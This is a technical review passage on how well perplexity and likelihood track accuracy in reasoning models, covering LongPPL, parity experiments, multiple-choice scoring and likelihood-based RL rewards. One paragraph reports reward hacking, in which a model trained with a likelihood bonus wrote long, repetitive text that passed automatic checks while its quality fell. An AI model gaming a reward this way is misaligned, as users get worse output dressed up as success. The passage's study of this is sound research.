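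Ordinary documents have no marked answer, so Fang and colleagues used a strong reference model to find the important tokens. They computed each token's log-probability twice, first with all the preceding text and then with only the last few thousand tokens. In a collection of government reports, the full text raised the log-probability of fewer than 10% of tokens by more than 2, making them over seven times as probable. They then calculated perplexity on these tokens alone, leaving out any that the reference model still predicted badly, and called the result LongPPL. They compared LongPPL with scores on three long-document benchmarks across a range of models. A useful perplexity measure should have a strong negative correlation with the scores.

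| Benchmark | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the problem is averaging over the wrong tokens, not log-likelihood itself. Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging is a problem, but reply that selecting by likelihood still gives the wrong model in their two-choice test, where each answer is a single token. Both are right about their own cases. Choosing better tokens would help Model A in the invented example, but not the overconfident model with 80% accuracy.

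Later work supports LongPPL for long documents. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to track models during extra training on long texts. Scores on long-document tasks kept rising as LongPPL improved. More training would probably have improved most measures, though, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of different models would be.

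Dilution is also less severe in short texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) concludes that perplexity on short texts predicts performance on short tasks well, but that the relationship weakens as texts get longer. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared styles of reasoning trace on Gemma-3 4B, LongPPL had rank correlations of only 0.60 and 0.62 with how well the styles worked, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The traces were short, and reweighting tokens can only help if it picks out the ones that decide a solution, which aren't necessarily the ones that depend on distant text.

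### A good method that the model rarely uses

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) constructed a task in which a decision at the start of the response determines the outcome. They also used parity, but trained on a mixture of long and short examples. The long examples, a share p of the total, gave the running parity after each bit before the final answer, while the short ones gave only the answer. It is extremely hard for a network to learn to compute the parity of 50 bits in one step, but easy to learn to update a running parity.

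With p = 0.25, greedy accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, through next-token training on about 10 million examples. Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to RL, and accuracy rose to 100% after very few more examples.

The model had already learned the long method but used it only a quarter of the time, as often as it appeared in the training data. Otherwise it guessed, giving a short answer that was right half the time. Its sampled accuracy was therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

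Greedy decoding hid this ability. A long response starts by repeating the first bit, and half of the short guesses match that bit. If a fraction p of the model's responses are long, then p + (1 − p)/2 of all its responses start with the first bit. After writing that bit, the model continues with a long response with probability 2p/(1 + p). When p is 0.25, this probability is 0.4 and the probability of stopping is 0.6, so greedy decoding always stops. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping when p exceeds 1/3, and the experiments with Transformers showed about the same threshold.

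RL makes long responses more common because they are correct more often. Tsilivis and colleagues analyse a simple version that trains only on the model's correct responses. Each round raises the share of long responses from p to 2p/(1 + p). If the share starts at 0.25, one round raises it to 0.4, which is past the threshold, so greedy accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%. The average NLL of a long response falls by less than 0.01 per token in that round.

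Tsilivis and colleagues report accuracy but not likelihood, which can be calculated from their formulas. The right-hand column below shows the values if RL continues until 99% of responses are long.

| | After next-token training | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Sampled accuracy | 62.5% | 99.5% |
| Marginal NLL of the correct answer | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| Average NLL of a response from the training mixture | 1.08 | 3.98 |

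The correct answer becomes much more likely, but the original examples become less likely because three-quarters of them are short responses, which the model now almost never writes. A researcher who measured NLL on held-out examples from the original mixture would conclude that RL had damaged the model, even though it now solves every problem.

Next-token training was still essential, even though greedy accuracy did not improve during it. When Tsilivis and colleagues started RL too early, the model sometimes never learned the task. RL also depended on next-token training in their multiplication experiments. On five-digit numbers, RL raised greedy accuracy from about 0 to 100%. On seven-digit numbers, when only 10% of the examples were long, the model never learned the long method during next-token training, and RL then failed as well.

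Parity is an artificial task, but the pattern also appeared in a pretrained model. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school-level word problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. The model's accuracy levelled off below that of a copy trained with all the solutions, and RL quickly closed the gap. Accuracy then kept rising, and the final responses looked different from the training examples, so using a known method more often can't fully explain the later gain.

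### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

In many multiple-choice tests, researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to each option and count the most probable one as its answer. Accuracy then depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model is right if the other three have 0.2 each and wrong if one of them has 0.6, but the NLL of the right option is 0.92 in both cases.

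NLL can also improve during training while accuracy falls. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while that of the strongest wrong option rises from 0.05 to 0.3, the NLL improves from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely scores on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-likelihood of the right option had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when they divided the right option's probability by the total for all the options, and it was lower still for accuracy. Larger models often gave more probability to both the right and wrong options, probably because they had become better at predicting plausible answers in general.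 For a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

The argument is limited because an answer NLL below 0.69 guarantees a correct choice. At that level, the right option has a probability above 0.5, so no other option can beat it. The same holds when a model writes a short answer without reasoning. If the whole answer has a probability above 0.5, each of its tokens must too, so greedy decoding will produce it. Sampled accuracy avoids the problem altogether because it doesn't depend on how the wrong options share the remaining probability.

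Later studies found that the likelihood of the right option can still be useful. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets and tested whether small models could predict which dataset would produce the better billion-parameter model. On five of ten benchmarks, the raw probability that small models assigned to the answers predicted this better than accuracy or measures that took the wrong options into account. As the small models approached the target size, accuracy and those other measures became the better predictors. The wrong options therefore seem to matter most once a model can do the task reasonably well.

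Showing the options in the prompt may also help, because the model can then put most of its probability on them. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) designed its prompts, including a survey task with lettered options, so that likelihood would predict accuracy. On a collection of psychology experiments, the NLL of the correct answer predicted accuracy along an S-shaped curve, with an r² above 0.4 on 15 of 24 tasks. However, an r² of 0.4 leaves 60% of the variation unexplained.

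### When a worse likelihood reveals a real fault

NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. In the two-choice formula, a model with 80% accuracy gets its lowest NLL, 0.50, when its confidence is also 0.8. At a confidence of 0.99, its NLL is 0.93, and the increase of 0.43 is due entirely to overconfidence.

The overconfidence that this penalty measures can matter in practice. The overconfident model's stated chance of error is 1%, but it is wrong 20% of the time. Someone who acts only on answers with a stated chance of error below 5% would act on all of its answers, and one in five would be wrong. The same person would never act on the answers of the model with 70% accuracy and a confidence of 0.7, so choosing by accuracy alone would give them the more dangerous model.

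But the penalty doesn't matter to someone who only wants the most correct answers, and it is easy to remove. Raising the temperature to about 3.3 would lower the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.8 without changing which answer it ranks highest. Its NLL would fall to 0.50, better than the 0.61 of the less accurate model.

Researchers saw likelihood get worse as accuracy improved in image classifiers before they studied this in reasoning models. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that a network can overfit the NLL, so that its held-out likelihood gets worse while its accuracy improves. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also got worse. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) links the problem to cross-entropy training, which tends to keep enlarging a network's weights. But higher accuracy doesn't have to make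 calibration worse. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image models of the time were among the best calibrated. Binary-reward RL has no built-in penalty for overconfidence, so a reasoning model's calibration may depend on the choice of reward.

NLL is easiest to defend as a proper score for short answers, where the true probability has a clear meaning. When the NLL covers a whole solution, the model that scores best is the one that uses each method and phrase as often as the people who wrote the test data. Tsilivis and colleagues say this property of the training loss is why their parity model faithfully reproduced the mix of long and short responses in its training data. After RL, the model stopped guessing, which is not a fault but made its NLL on the mixture worse.

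## Experiments that train one model with different rewards

Binary-reward RL doesn't penalize overconfidence, but some other rewards do. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several rewards by training copies of the same two small models on the same problems. They measured the likelihood of the reference answers and the share of problems solved. This design gives the most direct evidence on whether these measures improve together, because the copies that reason differ only in reward and random variation.

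### The models, data and rewards

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Two of the datasets, DeepScaleR and MATH (about 7,000 training problems), have short answers. The other two, Alpaca (about 50,000 general instructions and responses) and NuminaProof (theorems and proofs), have mostly long answers. In the main short-answer experiments, the model wrote 32 traces per problem, and the results are averages of two runs with different random seeds. For comparison, a copy of each model was trained with SFT to answer directly.

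Most of the rewards depend on the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the reference answer after it has written a trace. These probabilities are written p₁ to pₙ, and their product is P. The table shows each reward for the three-token answer 3/4 after three hypothetical traces. Only p₁ differs between the traces, while p₂ is always 0.9 and p₃ is always 0.8.

| Reward | Formula | p₁ = 0.4 | p₁ = 0.04 | p₁ = 0.0004 |
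|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if the sampled answer is correct, otherwise 0 | 0.288 on average | 0.029 on average | 0.0003 on average |
| Probability | P | 0.288 | 0.029 | 0.0003 |
| Average probability | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Log-probability | log P | −1.24 | −3.55 | −8.15 |
| Average log-probability | (log P) / n | −0.41 | −1.18 | −2.72 |
| JEPO | log of the average P over a group of traces | −2.25 for all three together | | |

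Zhou and colleagues proposed the probability reward as VeriFree, and Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of the average-probability reward in *RLPR*. JEPO, by Tang and colleagues, scores a group of traces together and credits each trace with the difference it makes to the group's score.

The rewards differ most when the right answer is very unlikely. Between the second trace and the third, the probability reward falls by less than 0.03, but the log-probability reward falls by 4.6. Log-probability training therefore puts a lot of weight on raising tiny probabilities to small ones, which hardly affects accuracy.

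The "binary" reward in these experiments had three levels. A correct answer earned 100 points, a wrong answer in the required format earned 10, and a response with no readable answer earned 0. The reward therefore also trained the format directly. The checker accepted only an exact match with the reference answer.

### Binary rewards and the likelihood of the answer

If reasoning training improves likelihood as a side effect, the perplexity of the reference answer should fall in the binary-reward runs. It fell clearly in only two of the four runs, both with Llama.

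| | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Greedy accuracy before | Greedy accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 67.3 | 13.9 | 17.1% | 42.7% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 137 | 16.9 | 10.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen, MATH | 8.9 | 8.3 | 21.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 13.1 | 34.9 | 14.0% | 38.3% |

Greedy accuracy rose by at least 18 percentage points in every run. Qwen's small improvement in perplexity on MATH is within the variation between the two seeds. The side effect is therefore real, but a large gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

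Answer format probably accounts for part of the difference between the models. Llama's very high starting perplexities suggest that it assigned low probability to answers in the dataset's format, so learning the format could lower its perplexity a lot. Qwen's perplexity started much lower and had less room to fall, which would make the harm from overconfidence easier to see.

The runs on DeepScaleR provide good evidence of overconfidence. Kwiatkowski and colleagues repeated the training with four traces per problem instead of 32, which allows a comparison of two binary-reward copies of Qwen.

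| Qwen on DeepScaleR | 4 traces per problem | 32 traces per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| Sampled accuracy | 31.6% | 38.6% |
| Perplexity | 13.9 | 34.9 |
| Average log-probability per token, estimated from 32 traces | −1.61 | −2.38 |

The two copies have almost the same greedy accuracy. But for the copy that trained on 32 traces, random sampling works as well as greedy decoding, which suggests that this copy puts nearly all of its probability on one answer, right or wrong. The checker requires an exact match, so equivalent answers in a different form would not have earned the full reward. This rules out another explanation, that the copy had switched to such answers.

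The perplexities in both tables use one trace per problem, so they overstate the marginal NLL. With 32 traces, the perplexity of one Qwen copy drops from 34.9 to 10.8, below the untrained model's single-trace 13.1. The untrained model would also have scored better with 32 traces, but there is no such estimate for it. The runs show that Qwen's single-trace perplexity rose, but not that its overall probability of giving the reference answer fell. The size of Llama's improvement is uncertain for the same reason.

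The side effect was also absent in a much larger model. Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 20,000 mathematics problems from the Numina collection. Binary-reward RL raised its accuracy on held-out problems, but the NLL of the reference answers, estimated from four traces, did not improve. They attribute this to equivalent answers, because their checker used algebra software to recognise different forms of the same expression. The flat NLL is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence.

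### The copy with the best likelihood is not the most accurate

The results for Llama on MATH show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Training | Perplexity | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| SFT without reasoning | 2.63 | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Binary reward | 13.9 | 42.7% | 41.4% |
| Probability reward | 7.14 | 44.2% | 41.4% |
| Average-probability reward | 2.95 | 44.0% | 38.4% |
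| Log-probability reward | 2.21 | 43.3% | 34.7% |
| Average log-probability reward | 2.25 | 43.7% | 34.8% |

The SFT copy has a far better perplexity than the binary-reward copy but solves only a third as many problems with greedy decoding. The SFT copy spreads its probability over plausible answers, and its perplexity corresponds to a typical probability of 38% for each correct token. The binary-reward copy is right about 41% of the time when it samples, but the problems it fails dominate its NLL. If it gave a probability of 1 to all the answers it gets right, its perplexity would imply a typical probability of only about 1% for each token of the correct answers to the problems it fails.

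The log-probability copy has the best perplexity in the table and greedy accuracy as good as the binary-reward copy's, so a model can do well on both measures. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the same pattern in all four combinations of model and dataset. The log-probability copies also had better perplexity than the SFT copies every time, although both had learned the same format. This comparison is the best evidence in the experiments that reasoning itself makes short answers more predictable, at least when the model is rewarded for predictability.

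Sampled accuracy was lower for the log-probability copy, at 34.7% compared with 41.4% for the binary-reward copy. Log-probability training makes the model keep some probability on every plausible answer, since the most likely one may be wrong. Greedy decoding ignores the alternatives, but random sampling sometimes picks one. The gap was larger on DeepScaleR, where log-probability training gave Llama 18.0% instead of 28.5% and Qwen 25.8% instead of 38.6%.

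The uncertainty seems to lie in the answer rather than in the choice of trace. For the log-probability copy of Llama on MATH, the reference answer's average log-probability per token improves only from −0.79 to −0.68 when the estimate uses 32 traces instead of one, so different traces give the answer similar probabilities. For the probability copy, it improves from −1.97 to −1.32, so the answer's probability depends much more on which trace the model writes.

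Perplexity is a particularly poor guide for choosing among these rewards. A perfect proxy would give a rank correlation of −1 between perplexity and sampled accuracy. Across the five reward-trained copies with 32 traces for each model and dataset, the published figures give correlations of 0.9 for both models on MATH and 1.0 for both on DeepScaleR, so copies with worse perplexity generally had better sampled accuracy. Their greedy accuracies are too close together, given the variation between seeds, to rank reliably.

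These correlations arise because the rewards differ mainly in how strongly they penalize confident mistakes, not because worse likelihood causes better accuracy. Fitting a temperature to each copy before computing the NLL would remove some of the difference and be a fairer test of what the copies have learned.

The probability reward, an intermediate case, has the same expected update as a binary reward when only one string counts as correct, and the two gave similar accuracies. But the copies trained with the probability reward had lower perplexity in all four comparisons with 32 traces, and in three of the four with four traces. One likely reason is that the binary reward gives noisier updates. It makes the reference answer more likely after a trace only if the model happens to sample that answer, whereas the probability reward makes a small update every time. The points for correct format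 may also have contributed, since only the binary reward included them.

Zhou and colleagues argued against log-probability rewards partly because earlier results with them were worse than those with binary rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the weak result that Tang and colleagues reported on MATH to evaluation at temperature 1. Their own figures support this, since the disadvantage largely disappears with greedy decoding. Log-probability rewards are therefore better than binary rewards for greedy decoding, because they give the same accuracy with better likelihood. A binary or probability reward is better for someone who needs varied samples that are each likely to be right.

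JEPO falls between them. With four traces per problem, its sampled accuracy was 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than that of the log-probability reward in all four comparisons. The 32-trace likelihoods were almost the same, except for Llama on MATH, where JEPO was slightly worse. These results fit its formula, in which one good trace can give the whole group a good score even if the others fail. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that JEPO had no strong advantage with greedy decoding and concluded that the extra complexity wasn't worthwhile.

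### With long answers, the model stops reasoning

For the two long-answer datasets, Kwiatkowski and colleagues report likelihood but not accuracy. The log-probability reward worked no better than SFT, and the reasoning traces almost disappeared.

| | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before training | 3.62 | 3.27 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
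| Perplexity after SFT | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Perplexity after log-probability reward | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Perplexity after probability reward | 3.62 | 3.27 | 4.84 | 3.66 |
| Trace length before training, in tokens | 474 | 226 | 134 | 84 |
| Trace length after log-probability reward | 9 | 5 | 14 | 17 |

The lengths include about five formatting tokens, so little or no reasoning was left. Training then amounts to SFT, which explains why the perplexities match to two decimal places.

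The probability reward failed for a different reason. At Llama's starting perplexity, a 300-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸, so the reward is effectively zero after every trace and the model has nothing to learn from. The average-probability reward avoids this because one unlikely token can't bring the whole score to zero. Training with it came close to SFT, but the traces also shrank, to between 9 and 15 tokens.

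To find out why the traces shrank, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained Llama write 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems. For a given NuminaProof problem, longer traces tended to give the reference proof a lower log-probability. The correlation was slightly positive when they pooled traces from all problems, but RL compares traces for the same problem, so only the correlation within problems matters. Shorter traces therefore tended to earn higher rewards from the start. The untrained model also predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after its own trace.

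On MATH, the log-probability reward also shortened the traces at first, but they lengthened again as training continued. Llama's traces averaged 327 tokens before training and 299 at the end. With the probability reward, the traces did not shorten at first, and the correlation within problems was slightly positive.

Three interventions kept the traces longer but did not improve the likelihood:

- A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved longer traces, but the reference answers became less likely than without it.
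- A penalty for traces below a minimum length, with thresholds from 100 to 500 tokens, had the same effect.
- In a "warm start", the model first learned to predict the reference proofs after traces that it had written itself. During RL the traces then settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity only matched that of SFT.

The warm start is the most informative of these, because it removes the initial disadvantage of having a trace in front of the answer. The model then kept its traces, but they still didn't help. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that it may take much more training to discover which tokens in a long trace are useful, or that a long answer may give the model enough computation to work things out as it goes, so that a separate trace adds little. They note that the first explanation doesn't account for the different behaviour of the two rewards on short answers. If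 the second is right, the benefit of a trace should decline gradually as answers get longer, which they propose to test with answers of intermediate length.

Ordinary outcome rewards can also eliminate reasoning. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that traces collapsed towards zero length under these rewards when the task was to predict subjective labels. A direct guess earned at least as much reward as a long trace. Under both kinds of reward, reasoning probably disappears because it doesn't improve the reward, rather than because the reward uses likelihood.

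### Longer training on proofs

Tang and colleagues did get a better likelihood with JEPO than with SFT on proofs. They used both methods to train Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 58,088 proofs, also from Numina, and measured NLL on held-out proofs. At both sizes, JEPO had a lower NLL than SFT after the same number of passes through the data, and it levelled off at a lower value. They show the size of the advantage only in plots, not in numbers.

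The training differed in several ways from the runs in which JEPO only matched SFT.

| | Tang and colleagues | Kwiatkowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 and 70 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Problems per update | 128 for the smaller model, 64 for the larger | 8 |
| Traces per problem | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | Small | None in the main runs |

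Kwiatkowski and colleagues also estimate that the earlier training was about ten times as long as theirs. They conclude that reasoning may eventually help with proofs, but only with much more computation. This is reasonable, but many other settings also changed, so the length of training may not explain the different results. Model size is an equally plausible explanation, since a stronger model is more likely to write a useful plan for a proof.

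It is also unclear whether reasoning produced JEPO's advantage. Its update has one part that rewards good traces and another that trains the model directly on the reference proof. When Tang and colleagues reduced the weight of the direct part to 0.01, the 70-billion-parameter model improved much more slowly, and without that part its NLL levelled off at a worse value. Most of the learning therefore seems to come from imitating the proofs. SFT imitates them too, but JEPO shows the model each proof after four different traces. Tang and colleagues note that this makes the training more diverse, which could reduce overfitting even if the traces contained no useful reasoning. A control that placed irrelevant text of the same length before each proof would help to distinguish the effect of reasoning from that of diversity.

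The comparison also favours JEPO in that it counts passes through the data rather than computation, and JEPO has to generate four traces for every proof.

### Evidence from VeriFree, RLPR and NOVER

VeriFree seems to support likelihood as a proxy. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions whose answers have fewer than seven tokens. For the largest model, which has eight billion parameters, they compared the average probability of the reference answer after the model's trace with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The correlation over training was 0.82, and they conclude that this probability is an effective measure of reasoning ability.

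But average probability differs from average log-probability. For exact-match answers, the average probability is the sampled accuracy, so it should track greedy accuracy closely. Unlike the NLL, it hardly depends on how improbable the failed answers are. The result therefore supports averaging probabilities before taking any logarithm, and it doesn't conflict with the poor perplexity of the probability-reward copies. The result also comes from a single training run in which both quantities tended to rise, which makes a high correlation easy to obtain.

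VeriFree's traces generally got longer. On MMLU-Pro, the eight-billion-parameter model's average response grew from 613 to 776 tokens. This agrees with the finding that probability rewards don't shorten reasoning when answers are short.

RLPR provides better evidence that likelihood can distinguish good reasoning from bad on the same problem. Yu and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 100 questions, half from a mathematics dataset and half from a general one, and had people judge whether each response was correct. They measured how well different rewards ranked correct responses above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a model trained to check answers scored 0.69. The average probability of the reference answer scored about 0.90, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on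 unreliable checkers.

This test compares several responses to one question, all scored by one model, so the model's general confidence and the question's difficulty cancel out. Comparisons between separately trained models don't have this advantage. Likelihood can therefore be a good reward during training but a poor metric for choosing between the trained models.

How the reward combines token probabilities also matters. When Yu and colleagues replaced the average with a normalized product, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on the Minerva mathematics problems. Both of the lower scores are below the untrained model's. For the short answers in MATH and DeepScaleR, the choice between probability and average probability made little difference to greedy accuracy. Answer length probably explains the contrast, because a longer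 answer is more likely to contain at least one token with a very low probability.

RLPR averaged 53.6% across seven tests, slightly better than the 52.6% for a rule-based binary reward, with answers sampled at temperature 1. In the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the average-probability reward did worse than the binary one at that temperature. The training data may explain the different results, since the rule-based checker is unreliable on the general questions that RLPR trained on. The updates also differ. RLPR reinforces the answer that the model sampled, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues' version also trains directly on the reference answer, which may make the model spread its probability more widely.

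The two research groups disagree about whether VeriFree works better than a reward from a trained checking model. Zhou and colleagues found that it did slightly better on MMLU-Pro, where their largest model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the checker. When Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree on an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 53.8%, below the 55.4% of a model trained with a similar checker. They also found VeriFree sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* adds that scores for the same method vary between papers that use different graders, so differences of one or two points between papers mean little.

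All of these rewards undervalue correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. The problem seems small for short mathematical answers, since Zhou and colleagues gained only slightly by adding equivalent forms of each answer, but it should be greater for free text. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) addresses this by measuring how likely the model is to write the reference answer after giving its own. If the two answers agree, this probability should be high even when the wording differs.

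*NOVER* (2025) suggests that reasoning can help with longer answers even when it doesn't improve their likelihood. It ranks the traces for each question by the perplexity of the reference answer and uses the rank as the reward, so extreme values have no extra influence. On a mixture of general reasoning, story writing, social understanding and translation, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 47.3% with this method, compared with 38.9% after SFT. The 3B model averaged 39.4% and 30.5%, respectively. These are task scores, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only the likelihood of long answers. The results are compatible because a trace could lead to a better story without making the reference story more predictable. *NOVER* also penalized departures from the starting model much more strongly, which may have helped to preserve the traces.

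*GeneralThinker* and *OPERA*, both from 2026, build on these rewards but don't repeat the full comparison. *GeneralThinker* uses the log-probability of the reference answer to give more detailed feedback than a binary reward. *OPERA* rewards individual reasoning steps that make the reference answer more likely, and reports that performance collapsed when RL started from a base model without SFT. The collapse is consistent with the finding that an untrained model's traces can make the reference answer harder to predict.

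All of these methods need a reference answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) instead added a bonus for responses that passed an automatic check and were likely under the starting model. The average log-likelihood of the responses rose from −1.50 to −0.68 per token, but their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to write long, repetitive text, and its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens.

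## Experiments that reward reasoning for predicting text

All the likelihood rewards described so far need a question and a recorded answer. Other researchers have applied similar rewards to ordinary text, where the text that comes next serves as the answer. Better likelihood is then the goal of the training rather than a side effect. It is unclear whether a model that learns to write useful notes before predicting text also becomes better at solving problems.

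### Hidden thoughts in Quiet-STaR

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B, an open base model, to write short hidden thoughts after every token of a web page. Untrained thoughts make the predictions worse, so the paper added a small network, the mixing head, which sets how much weight the prediction after a thought gets relative to the ordinary one. A thought's reward is the log-probability that the mixed prediction gives to the next few true tokens, minus the average across all thoughts at that position. RL then makes above-average thoughts more likely. The training ignored below-average thoughts because this made it more stable, and it kept an ordinary next-token loss.

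The model answered questions from GSM8K and from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, without having trained on either task. It answered directly, so its only reasoning was in its hidden thoughts.

| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| Hidden thoughts on C4, a general collection of web pages | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| Hidden thoughts on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages | 10.9% | 47.2% |

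Accuracy also rose with the length of the thoughts. With visible reasoning as well, and a majority vote over eight attempts, the model's score rose from 40.6% to 47.7%. That comparison used only 128 GSM8K problems, so the difference is about nine problems.

Zelikman and colleagues found that the thoughts did little on average to improve the prediction of arbitrary tokens, because they mainly helped with difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of a new step in a proof. A researcher who looked only at average plain-text NLL could have missed an 11-point gain on CommonsenseQA. In several runs, accuracy on the two tests eventually fell as training continued. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the role of the thoughts gradually changed because nothing in the training tied them to these tasks.

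### Exact-match rewards for the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which uses RL to train a model on next-token prediction. The model reads the beginning of a text, writes a reasoning trace and then predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise.

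The researchers started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that could already reason, and trained it on 4,428 competition problems and solutions from the OmniMATH dataset. Most tokens are easy to predict, so they first used a smaller model to select positions where its predictions were uncertain. They tested on 200 held-out samples and sorted positions into difficulty groups by entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Even the "easy" group excludes the most predictable positions, so no accuracy in that group is close to 100%.

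*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison and added a newer model, Qwen3-14B. The table gives the share of next tokens that each model predicted correctly.

| Model and source of the figures | Reasons first? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Dong and colleagues | No | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Dong and colleagues | Yes | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
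| RPT, Dong and colleagues | Yes | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Tian and colleagues | No | 42.0% | 31.7% | 19.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Tian and colleagues | Yes | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, Tian and colleagues | No | 47.9% | 34.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, Tian and colleagues | Yes | 8.5% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| RPT, Tian and colleagues | Yes | 48.7% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

Without special training, both models predicted the next token much less accurately when they reasoned first. Their accuracy on the easy group fell by more than 35 percentage points, even though both could reason well about mathematics problems. Tian and colleagues attribute this drop to the lack of explicit reasoning in pretraining.

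Some of the fall is probably due to formatting and the length limit. An exact match requires the right spacing as well as the right word, and a model that hasn't been trained on the task may get the spacing wrong. Tian and colleagues also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and Qwen3-14B used 1,577 on average, so it may often have reached the limit before answering. But neither problem affects likelihood, and the untrained Llama of Kwiatkowski and colleagues still predicted reference proofs less well after its own traces, so format and length are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

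RPT more than reversed the loss, but Dong and colleagues found it only three to four percentage points more accurate than direct prediction. This brought the model level with a direct-predicting version more than twice its size. The gain took a lot of computation, since the RPT model in the rerun wrote an average of 872 tokens to predict a single one. Dong and colleagues report accuracy rather than NLL, and a model trained this way could become more accurate and still have a worse perplexity, like the overconfident Qwen copies trained with binary rewards.

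RPT also improved performance on other tasks, raising accuracy with reasoning from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions.

On 200 problems with checkable answers, the starting model scored 51.2%, the RPT model 56.3%, and a control given ordinary next-token training on the same text 10.7%. Later RL raised the control to only 13.0%. The control had presumably become better at predicting written solutions, but it lost most of its ability to solve problems, probably because it learned to imitate the solutions in the dataset instead of writing the long traces it had relied on.

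Tian and colleagues made three changes to RPT. They gradually reduced the reasoning budget from 800 tokens to 160, moved from easier tokens to harder ones, and applied ordinary next-token likelihood training to all the tokens that RL did not use. Average next-token accuracy rose to 46.9% with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 59.1% with Qwen3-14B, compared with 35.9% for RPT. Without the likelihood training, the figures were 33.8% and 42.4%, so much of the improvement depended on that training rather than on rewarded reasoning.

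### How RLP rewards a thought

An exact-match reward gives no credit to a thought that raises the true token's probability from 0.01 to 0.3 if the model then states a different token. *RLP* (short for reinforcement learning pretraining) describes a method that rewards the change in probability itself. It works as follows:

1. The software picks one random position in a document, and the model reads the text up to that point.
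2. The model writes 16 separate thoughts about what might come next.
3. After each thought, the software records the probability that the model gives to the true next token.
4. A lagged copy of the model predicts the same token without a thought. After each update, the copy's parameters move 0.1% of the way towards those of the current model.
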